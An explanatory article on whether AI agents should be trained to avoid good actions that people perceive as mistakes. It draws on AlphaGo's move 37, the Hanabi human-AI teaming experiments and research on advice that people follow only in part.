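# Training AI agents to avoid actions that people read as mistakes

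## Good actions that look like mistakes

Developers often train AI agents by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. Some of the resulting actions serve the task well but look like mistakes to people who watch the agent or work beside it. A *perceived mistake* is an action that an observer judges worse than some available alternative, whether or not it is. Researchers in robotics, automated planning and game playing disagree about what developers should do when a perceived mistake is in fact a good action. Developers could train the agent to avoid such actions, which may reduce performance, or keep the actions and explain them.

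### Move 37

The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones, a move called a "shoulder hit". The Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity* recorded the reaction on the English broadcast. Michael Redmond, a professional player, called it "a very strange move" and could not tell whether it was good or bad. His co-commentator Chris Garlock said, "I thought it was a mistake." Lee left the room, came back, and took almost 16 minutes to reply.

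Google wrote at the end of the match that the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because it had first learned from human experts' games which moves people tend to choose, and only then improved by playing against itself. Redmond spoke to the programmers, and the next day he told the American Go E-Journal that they had looked in the program's files and found the move at the very edge of AlphaGo's search. AlphaGo's analysis of how the game might continue then moved it to first place. So AlphaGo chose the move for its expected consequences, even though it estimated that a person would be very unlikely to play it.

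The figure measures how rarely a person would choose the move, not how badly they would rate it. Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game.

People quickly changed their minds about move 37. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, wrote for Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching and called it a moment of inspiration. Ten years later, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators had at first thought the move was a mistake. He described it as decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

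DeepMind is not a neutral judge of its own program, and Redmond's account the day after the game was less enthusiastic. He thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, and that AlphaGo pulled ahead after Lee played a few slack moves. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a newer Go program, favored making one other exchange of stones first and then playing the same move as AlphaGo. This is good evidence that move 37 was strong, but it is less certain that it was the best move at that moment or that it decided the game.

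### Measuring whether an action is good

People could eventually settle the argument about move 37 because Go has a clear winner. In general, calling an action good when it looks bad requires a measure of "good" that does not depend on the observer. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo and most of the agents discussed here, provides such a measure.

At each step the agent is in a *state* s, which in Go is the position on the board. It takes an *action* a, here a legal move, and receives a *reward* r, a number that the designer has attached to what happens. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, such as one game, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

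G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events and other players' actions.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the value of an action, Q(s,a), as the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the agent plays as well as possible afterwards, the action with the highest Q is *task-optimal*, meaning that no other action can lead to a higher expected return. In Go, a designer can set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, with no discount, and Q is then the probability of winning.

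A task-optimal action can look wrong to an observer. Suppose action A brings a reward of 2 now and 1 on the next step, while action B brings nothing now and 5 on the next step. In both cases the episode then ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, A is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 and B is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent should choose B. Someone who counts only the immediate reward would see this as a mistake, because the agent gives up 2 points and appears to get nothing in return.

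### The four cases

Crossing the value of an action for the task with its appearance to an observer gives four cases.

| | Looks good to the observer | Looks bad to the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Good for the task | A car brakes for a pedestrian whom everyone can see. | AlphaGo plays move 37. |
| Bad for the task | A robot takes the short corridor, which the observer believes is open, and meets a locked door. | A card player throws away a card that the whole team knows it needs. |

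When a developer asks people to flag bad actions, people flag both real mistakes and good actions that look like mistakes, such as AlphaGo's move 37. They miss bad actions that look fine, such as a robot heading for a locked door. Removing every flagged action therefore discards some good actions and leaves some bad ones in place. How many of each depends on why people misjudge them.

### Why observers misjudge

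Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) argue in *Explicability?* that good actions can look like mistakes when the agent's model of the task differs from the model the observer thinks it has. The two can differ in the facts, the goal, the reward, the agent's abilities, or the amount of computation available to the agent and the observer.

The last of these is easiest to see in a game, where an agent may search many moves ahead while a person follows two or three, as in the example with A and B. The same person also makes the opposite error, approving of an action that helps at first but does more harm later. Chakraborti and colleagues suggested modelling "depth-bounded" humans, who consider plans only up to a certain length, and said that almost all the work they surveyed had assumed perfectly rational observers.

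False beliefs can mislead even an observer who calculates perfectly well. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a robot on a grid that could go straight to its goal but takes a longer route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct one. An observer who doesn't know about the arm sees a pointless detour. The same observer would approve if the robot went straight, even though it might hit the wall.

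Sometimes the observer understands the situation but wants something other than what the agent is rewarded for. A delivery robot rewarded for saving battery power will move slowly along a corridor, and a customer waiting for the parcel will think it is incompetent. The customer may be right to object. "Good for the task" means good by the reward that the designer wrote down, and if that reward leaves out something people care about, their objection is evidence against the reward. Teaching the customer how the robot works would not settle this disagreement, though it would settle one about an arm or a search depth.

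The remaining source of error is a missing convention. A *convention* is a meaning that partners attach to an action beyond what the rules of the task give it. Drivers who flash their headlights mean "go ahead" in some places and "I am coming through" in others, so a driver from elsewhere can misread a courteous signal as an aggressive one. Agents can acquire conventions during *self-play*, in which developers train or test an agent with copies of itself as partners. The copies may settle on conventions that a person would not recognise.

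### Hanabi

Much of the evidence on perceived mistakes comes from the card game Hanabi, which has become a standard test for cooperative agents because conventions matter so much in it. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules and proposes the game as a research benchmark.

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players work as a team to build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five. Players can see their partners' cards but never their own.

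On a turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint: name a colour or a number and point out every card in one partner's hand that matches it. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token and draws a replacement. A player may do this only when the team has fewer than eight tokens.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack, and completing a stack also recovers a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

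The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has taken one last turn. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Much of the earlier research instead counts the cards played before that point, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

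Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they must play. Good players therefore use each hint to convey more than its literal content. Even beginners assume that a partner who points at a card wants them to play it.

Experienced players use a more advanced tactic called the finesse. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora move in that order. Cora holds a red 2, which the team cannot use yet because nobody has played the red 1. Ann tells Cora that the card is a 2. Cora will probably take it for the white 2, which the team could use at once, and play it by mistake. Ben foresees this, and anyone who reads the hint literally would think Ann has just thrown away a life. But Ben assumes that Ann is trying to help, and her hint makes sense only if he holds the red 1, most likely as his newest card.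 He plays that card without seeing it, and Cora can then play her red 2, so the team gets two successful plays from one token.

The same hint fails if Ben does not know the tactic. He does something else, Cora plays the red 2, and the team loses a life. The Q value of Ann's hint therefore depends on who sits next to her, unlike the Q value of a move in the A-and-B example. Bard and colleagues saw this effect in the learning agents of the time, which reached reasonable scores with familiar partners but became unreliable with unfamiliar ones.

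Game theorists call an action *dominated* when some alternative is better whatever the other players do. The usual example in Hanabi is discarding a card that the player knows is playable. A finesse can look just as foolish, but it isn't dominated, because it is excellent with the right partner.

### Explicable, legible and predictable

Avoiding perceived mistakes is only one way for an agent to make sense to people. Researchers in robotics and planning have separate terms for these ways, although Chakraborti and colleagues complained that researchers used them with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. Behaviour is *explicable* when it is close to what the observer expects, *legible* when it lets an observer infer the agent's goal, and *predictable* when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would forecast.

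Suppose a friend is crossing a park to a bakery, and there is a post office a few metres to the bakery's right. Unlike a stranger sitting on a bench, you know where she is going.

- She takes one of two equally short paths around a pond. You find this perfectly sensible, so it is explicable, but you could not have forecast which path she would choose, and the stranger cannot tell which building she is heading for.
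- She swings far out to the left across the open lawn. The stranger now guesses the bakery, so the walk is legible. You would not have expected the detour, and you cannot say what line she will take from there.
- She enters a long fenced lane with a single exit midway between the two buildings. From then on you can forecast nearly every step, so the rest of the walk is predictable. It is still a strange way to go, and the stranger learns nothing about her goal.

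The conflict between these properties also occurs with real observers. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) used a mathematical model to predict that making a robot's movements more legible could make them less predictable, and their experiments supported this prediction.

Move 37 was a failure of explicability. Everyone in Seoul knew that AlphaGo's goal was to win, so signaling that goal more clearly would not have helped. Explicability can also change while the agent acts. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the start of a plan may look wrong and then look right after further actions. Commentators surveyed at move 37 would have labeled the move differently a hundred moves later.

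### The proposal

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) argues that cooperative agents should be trained to avoid actions that people may perceive as irrational, as well as to score well on the task. Citing bounded rationality, the limits on how much information a person can process, the paper assumes that people who know a task well can spot dominated actions over a short horizon. An agent that plans further ahead may choose an action, such as move 37, that has a high payoff and is not dominated but looks dominated for the next few moves. This appearance does no harm against an opponent but may break trust between partners, so the paper recommends either training such actions out or explaining them to the human beforehand.

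They present part of this as a hypothesis. Their experiment had 241 people play Hanabi with various agents, and it linked lower ratings to one kind of dominated action, discarding a card known to be playable. Training an agent not to do this shouldn't hurt the team's performance. But the recommendation also covers good actions that only look dominated, and avoiding those means accepting a lower return in exchange for a partner's confidence.

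Hanabi gives a reason to think that avoiding good actions that look like mistakes can be worthwhile. A partner has to act on what a hint appears to mean, so a clever hint may become a mistake if the partner reads it as one, and an agent that avoids it loses nothing with that partner. In AlphaGo's match in Seoul, by contrast, the commentators' opinions of its moves did not affect the game. A penalty on moves that professionals take for errors would have counted against move 37 without winning AlphaGo any more games.

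## Finding out which actions people object to

Developers first have to find out which of an agent's actions people see as mistakes. They can ask people to mark individual actions as they happen. They can also have people rate each of several agents as a whole, then check which actions the unpopular agents take more often than the popular ones. Siu and colleagues used both methods in the Hanabi experiment that led them to propose training agents to avoid such actions.

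### The 2025 experiment

Siu and colleagues began without any people. They collected publicly available Hanabi agents, had each one play 125 two-player games with every other, and measured how it behaved. They left out agents that imitate human players, because the developers had not released them. From the rest they chose eight that differed widely on their measurements:

- RandomBot, which picks any legal move at random.
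- SmartBot and HolmesBot, which follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. SmartBot's rules include common human conventions.
- Other-Play and Any-Play, which learned by reinforcement learning and which their developers designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.
- Three versions of an off-belief agent, which also learned by reinforcement learning, but with a method that discourages arbitrary conventions.

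In an online experiment, 245 adults, most of them from a subject pool at MIT, played games with AI agents. A server fault lost four participants' scores, which left 241. Participants watched a video about the rules and answered questions about sample positions, and the researchers screened out anyone who got too many wrong. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each agent did not count. The researchers randomly chose the agents and their order, and participants knew them only as the "first bot" and the "second bot". Participants earned $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to want a partner who scored well.

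After each set of four games, participants answered eight questions on a seven-point scale. Siu and colleagues added up six of the answers to get a *teamwork rating*. They covered how good the teamwork was, whether the person and bot understood each other's intentions, whether the person trusted the bot and could predict it, and how well the team would do in future. The paper gives the rating's range as 0 to 35, although the lowest and highest possible totals of six seven-point answers differ by 36.

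The participants also had a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers asked them to click it whenever a move seemed questionable and told them that clicking would not change how the partner played. They did not define "questionable" or give examples, so that participants would apply their own standards.

### Three counts

To connect these reactions to particular actions, Siu and colleagues counted three kinds of move that a person can recognise without thinking beyond the current turn:

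- G1: discarding a card that the player knows is playable.
- G2: playing a card that the player knows is unplayable.
- G3: playing a card that the player knows is playable.

G1 and G2 are dominated over a single turn, because a player who knows that a card is playable can always play it and score a point, and a player never has to lose a life by playing a card that cannot go on any stack. G3 scores a point immediately, although another move may be worth more in the long run. A G1 discard can turn out to be harmless over several turns, for instance when the partner holds another copy of the card and knows it, but the definition covers only the current turn.

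The researchers took the counts from the games between agents. The table gives each as a percentage of the agent's turns.

| Agent | G1: discards known playable card | G2: plays known unplayable card | G3: plays known playable card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 13.1 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Other-Play | 0.1 | 1.2 | 10.9 |
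| Any-Play | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| SmartBot | 0.4 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| HolmesBot | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| RandomBot | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

Siu and colleagues think RandomBot's low G2 figure comes from losing early rather than from good play. RandomBot uses up its three lives so quickly that it rarely holds a card it knows to be unplayable. They suspect the same of HolmesBot, whose games were also short.

They then correlated each count with the teamwork ratings. RandomBot is an outlier on many of the measurements, so they did this both with and without it.

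| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, without RandomBot | With RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the human-AI pair | 0.203 | 0.350 |
| G1 | −0.200 | −0.447 |
| G3 | 0.166 | 0.421 |
| G2 | 0.058 (not significant) | 0.332 |

Without RandomBot, people gave lower ratings to agents that more often discarded known playable cards, and G1 predicted the rating about as well as the pair's actual score did. G1 is useful to developers because a training program could compute it continuously without human participants. Neither correlation is strong, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The variety of an agent's moves predicted ratings somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.301.

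### How far the ratings can be trusted

Siu and colleagues report that the teamwork rating drops 9 points for every additional 1% of G1 moves, and suggest that developers could use figures like this to decide how heavily to weight such moves in a training reward. This figure is unsuitable for that purpose because the seven agents behind it made G1 moves on between 0.0% and 0.5% of their turns, so no two of them differ by even 1%. Over that range, the fitted line predicts a difference of about 4.5 points. Extended to RandomBot's 4.1%, it predicts a drop of 37 points, which is more than the whole scale. When the researchers included RandomBot, the slope fell to about 2.5 points for each 1%.

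The paper also says that more G1 moves *cause* the drop, which a comparison between ready-made agents cannot establish. The off-belief agents made very few G1 moves, but they also scored well with copies of themselves and played more known playable cards than most of the others. People may have liked them for any of these reasons. Siu and colleagues tried to separate the effects by putting all their measurements into one regression, but found that the measurements were too closely correlated to give a stable result.

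The correlation is also based on only seven agents, despite the several hundred ratings. Everyone who played with SmartBot gave their own rating, but all of those ratings are paired with the same G1 rate, 0.4%, because the rate comes from SmartBot's games with other agents. Adding an eighth agent with few G1 moves and an irritating style could change the correlation considerably.

The G2 result depends heavily on which agents are included. With all eight, the correlation is positive, which would suggest that people like partners who knowingly waste lives. It disappears when RandomBot is left out. When the researchers also removed HolmesBot, the correlation became negative (−0.155), but its p-value of 0.003 was just above the threshold of 0.00278 that they had set to allow for running many tests. Removing both agents was reasonable, since short games offer few chances to make a G2 move. It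 would have been better to keep every agent and count G2 moves as a share of the turns on which the agent held a card it knew was unplayable.

The number of G2 moves cannot explain most of the gap in people's ratings of the agents. Other-Play and Any-Play, which got low ratings, made such moves on 1.2% of their turns. Two of the off-belief agents did so on 1.0%, yet people rated the off-belief agents among the best. These figures make it doubtful that relatively frequent G2 moves help explain the low ratings, as Siu and colleagues suggest they may. (The paper's text says that every agent except Other-Play stayed below 0.5%, but its table puts six of the eight at 0.8% or higher.)

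### What the button recorded

The button gives more direct evidence, because each click refers to a single move. G1 moves accounted for 13% of the clicks that followed a discard by the agent, and G2 moves accounted for 43% of those that followed a play. Siu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people react badly to dominated moves.

Whether 13% is a lot depends on how common G1 discards were. Suppose an agent discards on a third of its turns. If it makes G1 moves on 0.1% of turns, as Other-Play does, they are 0.3% of its discards. They would receive 13% of the clicks only if each drew about 50 times as many as an ordinary discard. If RandomBot also discards on a third of its turns, G1 moves are about 12% of its discards, and people clicking at random would produce nearly the same 13%. The published figure combines all the agents, and RandomBot may well have drawn a large share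 of the clicks, so it is hard to say which calculation is closer.

The 43% for plays is harder to dismiss. RandomBot hardly ever makes a G2 move, and no other agent does so on much more than 1% of its turns. If an agent plays a card on a third of its turns, about 3% of its plays received 43% of the clicks. These rates come from games between agents and may differ in games with people, but they would have to be many times higher for the 43% to be unsurprising. So the ratings mainly support G1, while the clicks support G2 more strongly.

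G1 and G2 leave 87% of the clicks after discards and 57% of the clicks after plays unexplained, and neither applies to hints. Training an agent never to make a G1 or G2 move would therefore leave most of these objections in place.

Some of the remaining clicks probably occur because the person can see the agent's hand and the agent cannot. If the agent discards a card that the team needs, the person sees a blunder, even if the choice was reasonable given what the agent knew. Other clicks may be for good hints or plays that the person did not understand. The published analysis doesn't separate the remaining clicks into these groups.

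G1 and G2 moves are real errors over one turn, so the experiment did not test the part of the proposal about good moves that look bad. To test it, the researchers would have needed an estimate of each move's value that did not depend on the participants' opinions.

### The 2021 experiment

The idea of counting "irrational" moves came from an earlier, smaller study by members of the same group. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents, SmartBot and Other-Play. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular because it held the record for games between agents that had not trained together.

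Twenty-nine adults took part by video conference. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order. Participants rated every game and compared the two agents at the end.

The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants' opinions of them did. Participants preferred SmartBot overall, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and considered it more reliable and a better player. They were split only on which agent had demanded more mental effort. Some said that Other-Play took little effort because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

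Even people who did very well with Other-Play disliked it. Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with it, and all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, says in its own account of the study that all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent. The paper reports only a statistically significant preference across the group. The laboratory's account also includes participants' comments. One reported a headache from the stress of Other-Play's bad moves. Another thought the rule-based agent was "dumb but workable", while Other-Play seemed to know the rules but didn't play like a member of a team. According to the laboratory, strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust most, especially when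 they had no immediate benefit. However, participants rated whole games, so the evidence about particular moves consists of comments like these.

Participants in the 2021 experiment clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, but those in the 2025 experiment gave the two agents comparable ratings. The later paper nevertheless says that its result largely supports the earlier one. Differences in the participants' skill may explain the change. In 2021, 19 of the 29 participants rated their own experience of Hanabi above 5 out of 7. These experts rated Other-Play much lower than the ten less experienced players did, but the two groups agreed about SmartBot. The less experienced players rated both agents about the same. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or higher, and many had never played. If novices don't distinguish between the agents, a sample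 with many novices will show a smaller difference. The researchers collected the data to test this but left the analysis to future work.

Siu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that developers could add a filter to stop learned agents from making "obvious" mistakes, or change the reward to penalise "trust-breaking" moves more heavily. The G1 count doesn't seem to measure what bothered their participants, because in the later measurements SmartBot, the agent they preferred, discarded known playable cards on 0.4% of its turns, four times as often as Other-Play.

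### Errors that depend on conventions

One participant in 2021 complained about Other-Play: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". This may or may not describe a G1 move. If the participant meant the hint as a request to play the card, they would think the agent had ignored the request by discarding it, but a program that counts only what the hint literally established would record the discard of a card the agent knew little about.

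*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much human players rely on such unstated meanings. For each card they played, it calculated the probability that the card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In the paper's example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would succeed. With all the visible copies excluded, the card could be any of eight, and three of those are playable, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%.

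They applied this to 9,017 plays in 425 games between people on hanab.live, a public website for the game. Based on literal information alone, 42.1% of the plays were certain to succeed and the average probability of failure was 31.4%, but only 5.3% failed. In the 65% of plays where a single hint had pointed to the card, the literal probability of failure was 41.1% and the actual rate was 5.5%. The site's community publishes a set of conventions, so these players probably use them more than most people do. Some could also have exchanged information outside the game, which the records would not show.

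Counting only literally known cards would miss many of the moves that players like these consider obvious. More than half of their successful plays would not qualify as G3, and a partner's discard of the same cards would not qualify as G1. A developer has to model these players' conventions as well as the rules of the game to find the errors they object to.

Fukushima and colleagues also give a way to detect bad hints, which the three counts do not cover. They analysed older games in which 228 people had played with three rule-based agents, chosen at random for each game. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, consider how the person will interpret a hint when choosing it, and the third, Outer, does not. When a person responded to a hint by playing a card, the card failed 30.8% of the time after a hint from Outer, 8.3% after one from Intentional and 7.6% after one from Full. Outer's hints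 ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's hand than the other agents' hints did, but they more often pointed to cards that were not playable. The same difference in failed plays appeared among people who played with more than one of the agents, so it was not simply due to Outer having worse partners.

A developer can use the game records to find the hints that led a partner to lose a life, without asking anyone's opinion. This method would miss hints that annoyed people but did no harm.

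### Rating scales

A team that changes an agent's behaviour will also want to know whether people find the new version a better partner. In both of their experiments, Siu and colleagues used questionnaires adapted from research on how smoothly people and robots work together. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, have since developed two scales for this purpose and tested them in three studies with 409 participants in total.

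Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how the partner behaved during one joint task, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements that measure whether the person felt part of a team. Three are about the team as a whole, three about the partner's contribution and three about the person's own. Answers on both scales run from 1 to 6.

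In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and Rainbow, an agent trained by reinforcement learning with Piers as its partner. The average scores were as follows.

| Partner | Perceived Cooperativity | Teaming Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Piers (rule-based) | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Rainbow (learned) | 2.4 | 3.3 |

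Participants' ratings of the two agents, Piers and Rainbow, differed clearly on both scales. The difference between Piers and a human partner was small on Perceived Cooperativity and not significant on Teaming Perception. Participants learned whether their partner was a person or a program after the games but before they filled in the questionnaire, so some of the human partners' advantage could come from knowing this. It would not affect the comparison between Piers and Rainbow, since both were programs.

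The three statements about one's own contribution worked badly. People rated themselves about the same with every partner (4.5 with a person, 4.7 with Piers and 4.6 with Rainbow), and their answers to the three statements did not agree well with each other. A team that uses the Teaming Perception Scale to compare Hanabi agents should report the other two parts separately, because the average of all nine statements understates the difference between partners.

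Attig and colleagues have not yet linked the scores to error rates or task performance. Rainbow may have scored low because its good moves were hard to understand, or because it played badly. The second explanation is plausible, since agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with other partners. A developer can use the scales to find out that people dislike working with an agent, but not to find out which moves are responsible or whether those moves were wrong.

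### What a team should record

To separate real mistakes from good actions that only look like mistakes, a team has to compare people's judgements with an independent standard. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system has to find it and place it. They showed 210 people recorded moves that they had already classified as correct or wrong. People who saw only the system's original message accepted 78% of the wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling correct placements from wrong ones. When the system instead described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on moves that the researchers knew to be wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the correct ones. The researchers needed both figures to tell whether people had become better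 at spotting errors or just more suspicious of everything.

Recorded games also let a team look in advance for good moves that look bad, which are probably rare in ordinary play, and show each one to many people. But the observers have nothing at stake. Those in the puzzle study could not affect what happened next, and a player who has just lost a life because of a partner's hint may be less forgiving than an observer. A team could use live games to find out what people object to and recorded games to find out how often the objections are right.

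In either case, four things are worth recording for each move.

For each move, the record should include whether the person flagged it and the full position, including what the agent knew and what the person could see. The record should also include a sample of moves that nobody flagged. These unflagged moves supply the base rates missing from the published button data and let the team look for bad moves that people accepted.

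In Hanabi, a team can estimate the value of a move by simulating many continuations of the game after that move and after each alternative, then comparing the average scores. The simulation should vary the hidden cards in ways consistent with what the agent knew, so that bad luck does not count against the agent. It also needs a realistic model of the human partner. If it uses copies of the agent instead, it will overestimate the value of hints, such as the finesse, that work only with a partner who knows the tactic.

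*The skill of the observer.* The 2021 results suggest that experts and novices can disagree about the same agent. An expert may object because the agent made a real error that a novice would miss, or because it broke a convention that novices don't know. Observers can easily rate their own skill, but a short test using positions with clear best moves would measure more directly how well they judge play.

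*The person's judgement before and after the outcome.* People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, and a questionnaire at the end of a game cannot separate their view of the decision from their reaction to the result. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), a small chess experiment, compared participants' ratings of an AI teammate after wins with those after losses and draws to check whether the result had influenced them. Participants won 13 of the 21 games, leaving only eight for comparison, and comparing ratings this way cannot recover what anyone thought of a move when it was made. It is better to ask about the move both before and after its outcome is known. In Hanabi, a card is revealed to everyone as soon as it is played, so a recorded game would have to pause before the reveal to get a first answer unaffected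 by the outcome. The second question can come a few turns later, when the purpose of the move may be clearer. If the person withdraws the objection, as the commentators on move 37 did, the move may have needed only time or an explanation. If the move scores well in simulations but an experienced player still objects to it, the team should check its model of the human partner before concluding that the player is wrong.

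## Deciding whether to train the action out

When people object to an action that is good for the task, a developer has to decide whether the objection is a reason to train the action out. That depends on how people respond. They may like the agent less but keep working with it as before. Or they may change their behaviour in ways that make the joint result worse, such as rejecting the agent's advice, redoing its work or giving up on it.

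If people change their behaviour when they read an action as a mistake, the agent's return already includes the resulting loss, provided that the developer measures the return with real people. An action that leads a partner to respond badly has a lower Q value with that partner, so an agent trained with such partners would learn to avoid it without a separate penalty, which would count the same loss twice.

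If the action's only effect is that people dislike the agent, the agent's return stays the same. The developer then has to decide how many points people's goodwill is worth, and measuring performance more carefully won't help with that decision. The 2021 Hanabi experiment looks like such a case, because participants clearly preferred one agent although the two agents' scores did not differ significantly.

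### Advice that people only sometimes follow

Suppose an assistant can give a person one of two pieces of advice. The unusual advice is worth 10 points if the person follows it, and the conventional advice is worth 8. A person who refuses the advice gets 5 points by acting alone. People follow the unusual advice 40% of the time, because it looks like a mistake, and the conventional advice 90% of the time. With these invented numbers, the expected values are:

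- Unusual advice: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.0
- Conventional advice: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7

A developer who trained the assistant with simulated people who always obey would see a 2-point advantage for the unusual advice over the conventional advice. With real people, the unusual advice is 0.7 points worse, so switching to the conventional advice would improve the result.

Small changes to the numbers can reverse this. If people followed the unusual advice more than 54% of the time, it would be the better choice again, so a good explanation might be enough. It would also be better if people scored more than 6.4 points without help. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) makes this second point about a system that recommends an acceleration to a driver. The value of a recommendation depends on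 how often drivers follow it and on what they do when they don't. In the paper's simulations, which used synthetic driver responses, a program that learned both of these things from past responses beat one that assumed full compliance.

The example also depends on people following one piece of advice more often than the other. If they followed both 60% of the time, the unusual advice would be worth 8.0 and the conventional advice 6.8. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows more generally that when each decision stands alone and people follow all advice equally often, the best advice doesn't depend on how often they follow it.

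Good advice can do harm in a series of decisions, even when a person is equally likely to accept each suggestion, because they may follow the first step of a plan and then abandon it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example. Going left at the start earns 0.5 points and ends the game. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. The plan that scores highest is to go right twice. Without help, an inexperienced user who goes left at the start, and who would guess at the second choice, earns 0.5 points.

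Now suppose an assistant always suggests going right and the user follows each suggestion with probability α. The user reaches the second choice with probability α. Once there, they go right with probability α + (1 − α)/2, which gives an expected α points. The expected total is therefore

(1 − α)/2 + α²

This is more than 0.5 only when α is above 0.5. A user who follows a quarter of the suggestions gets about 0.44 points and would be better off without the assistant.

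Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that for any acceptance rate between 0 and 100%, advice that assumes full compliance can do worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the task. They give the example of a doctor and a new treatment, which is slightly better than the usual one if the doctor follows the advice throughout. But the doctor's own habits are wrong for patients who have started it. In one version, the doctor has to follow the advice more than 95% of the time to do better than with no advice.

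They also show how to avoid the problem. If the developer knows what people do by default and how often they follow advice, a standard planning method can find the best advice for those people, which never does worse than giving them none. In a simulation of machine maintenance where the operator's habit was never to repair anything, allowing for partial compliance made no difference when the operator followed at least 88% of the advice. Below that, ignoring partial compliance lost up to 13% of the achievable return.

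Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts with a range of guesses about the user's habits and willingness to accept advice, and updates them after each action. In a simulated navigation task, it did much better than an assistant giving task-optimal advice when users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions. When the researchers deliberately gave an assistant wrong estimates, it performed worst when the estimate of how often the user would accept advice was too high.

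Neither group tested its method on people. The closest thing to a field test that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where a program recommends a box size for each order. Researchers there changed the recommendations for orders on which workers were more likely than not to overrule the program. Workers then departed from the recommendations 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

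Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried to train this kind of adjustment into a classifier, a program that recommends a yes-or-no decision and gives a confidence level. They assumed that users accept confident recommendations and work out the rest for themselves, which takes time. Accuracy is wasted on cases that users redo anyway, so the researchers let the classifier get worse on those so that it could make more recommendations that users would accept.

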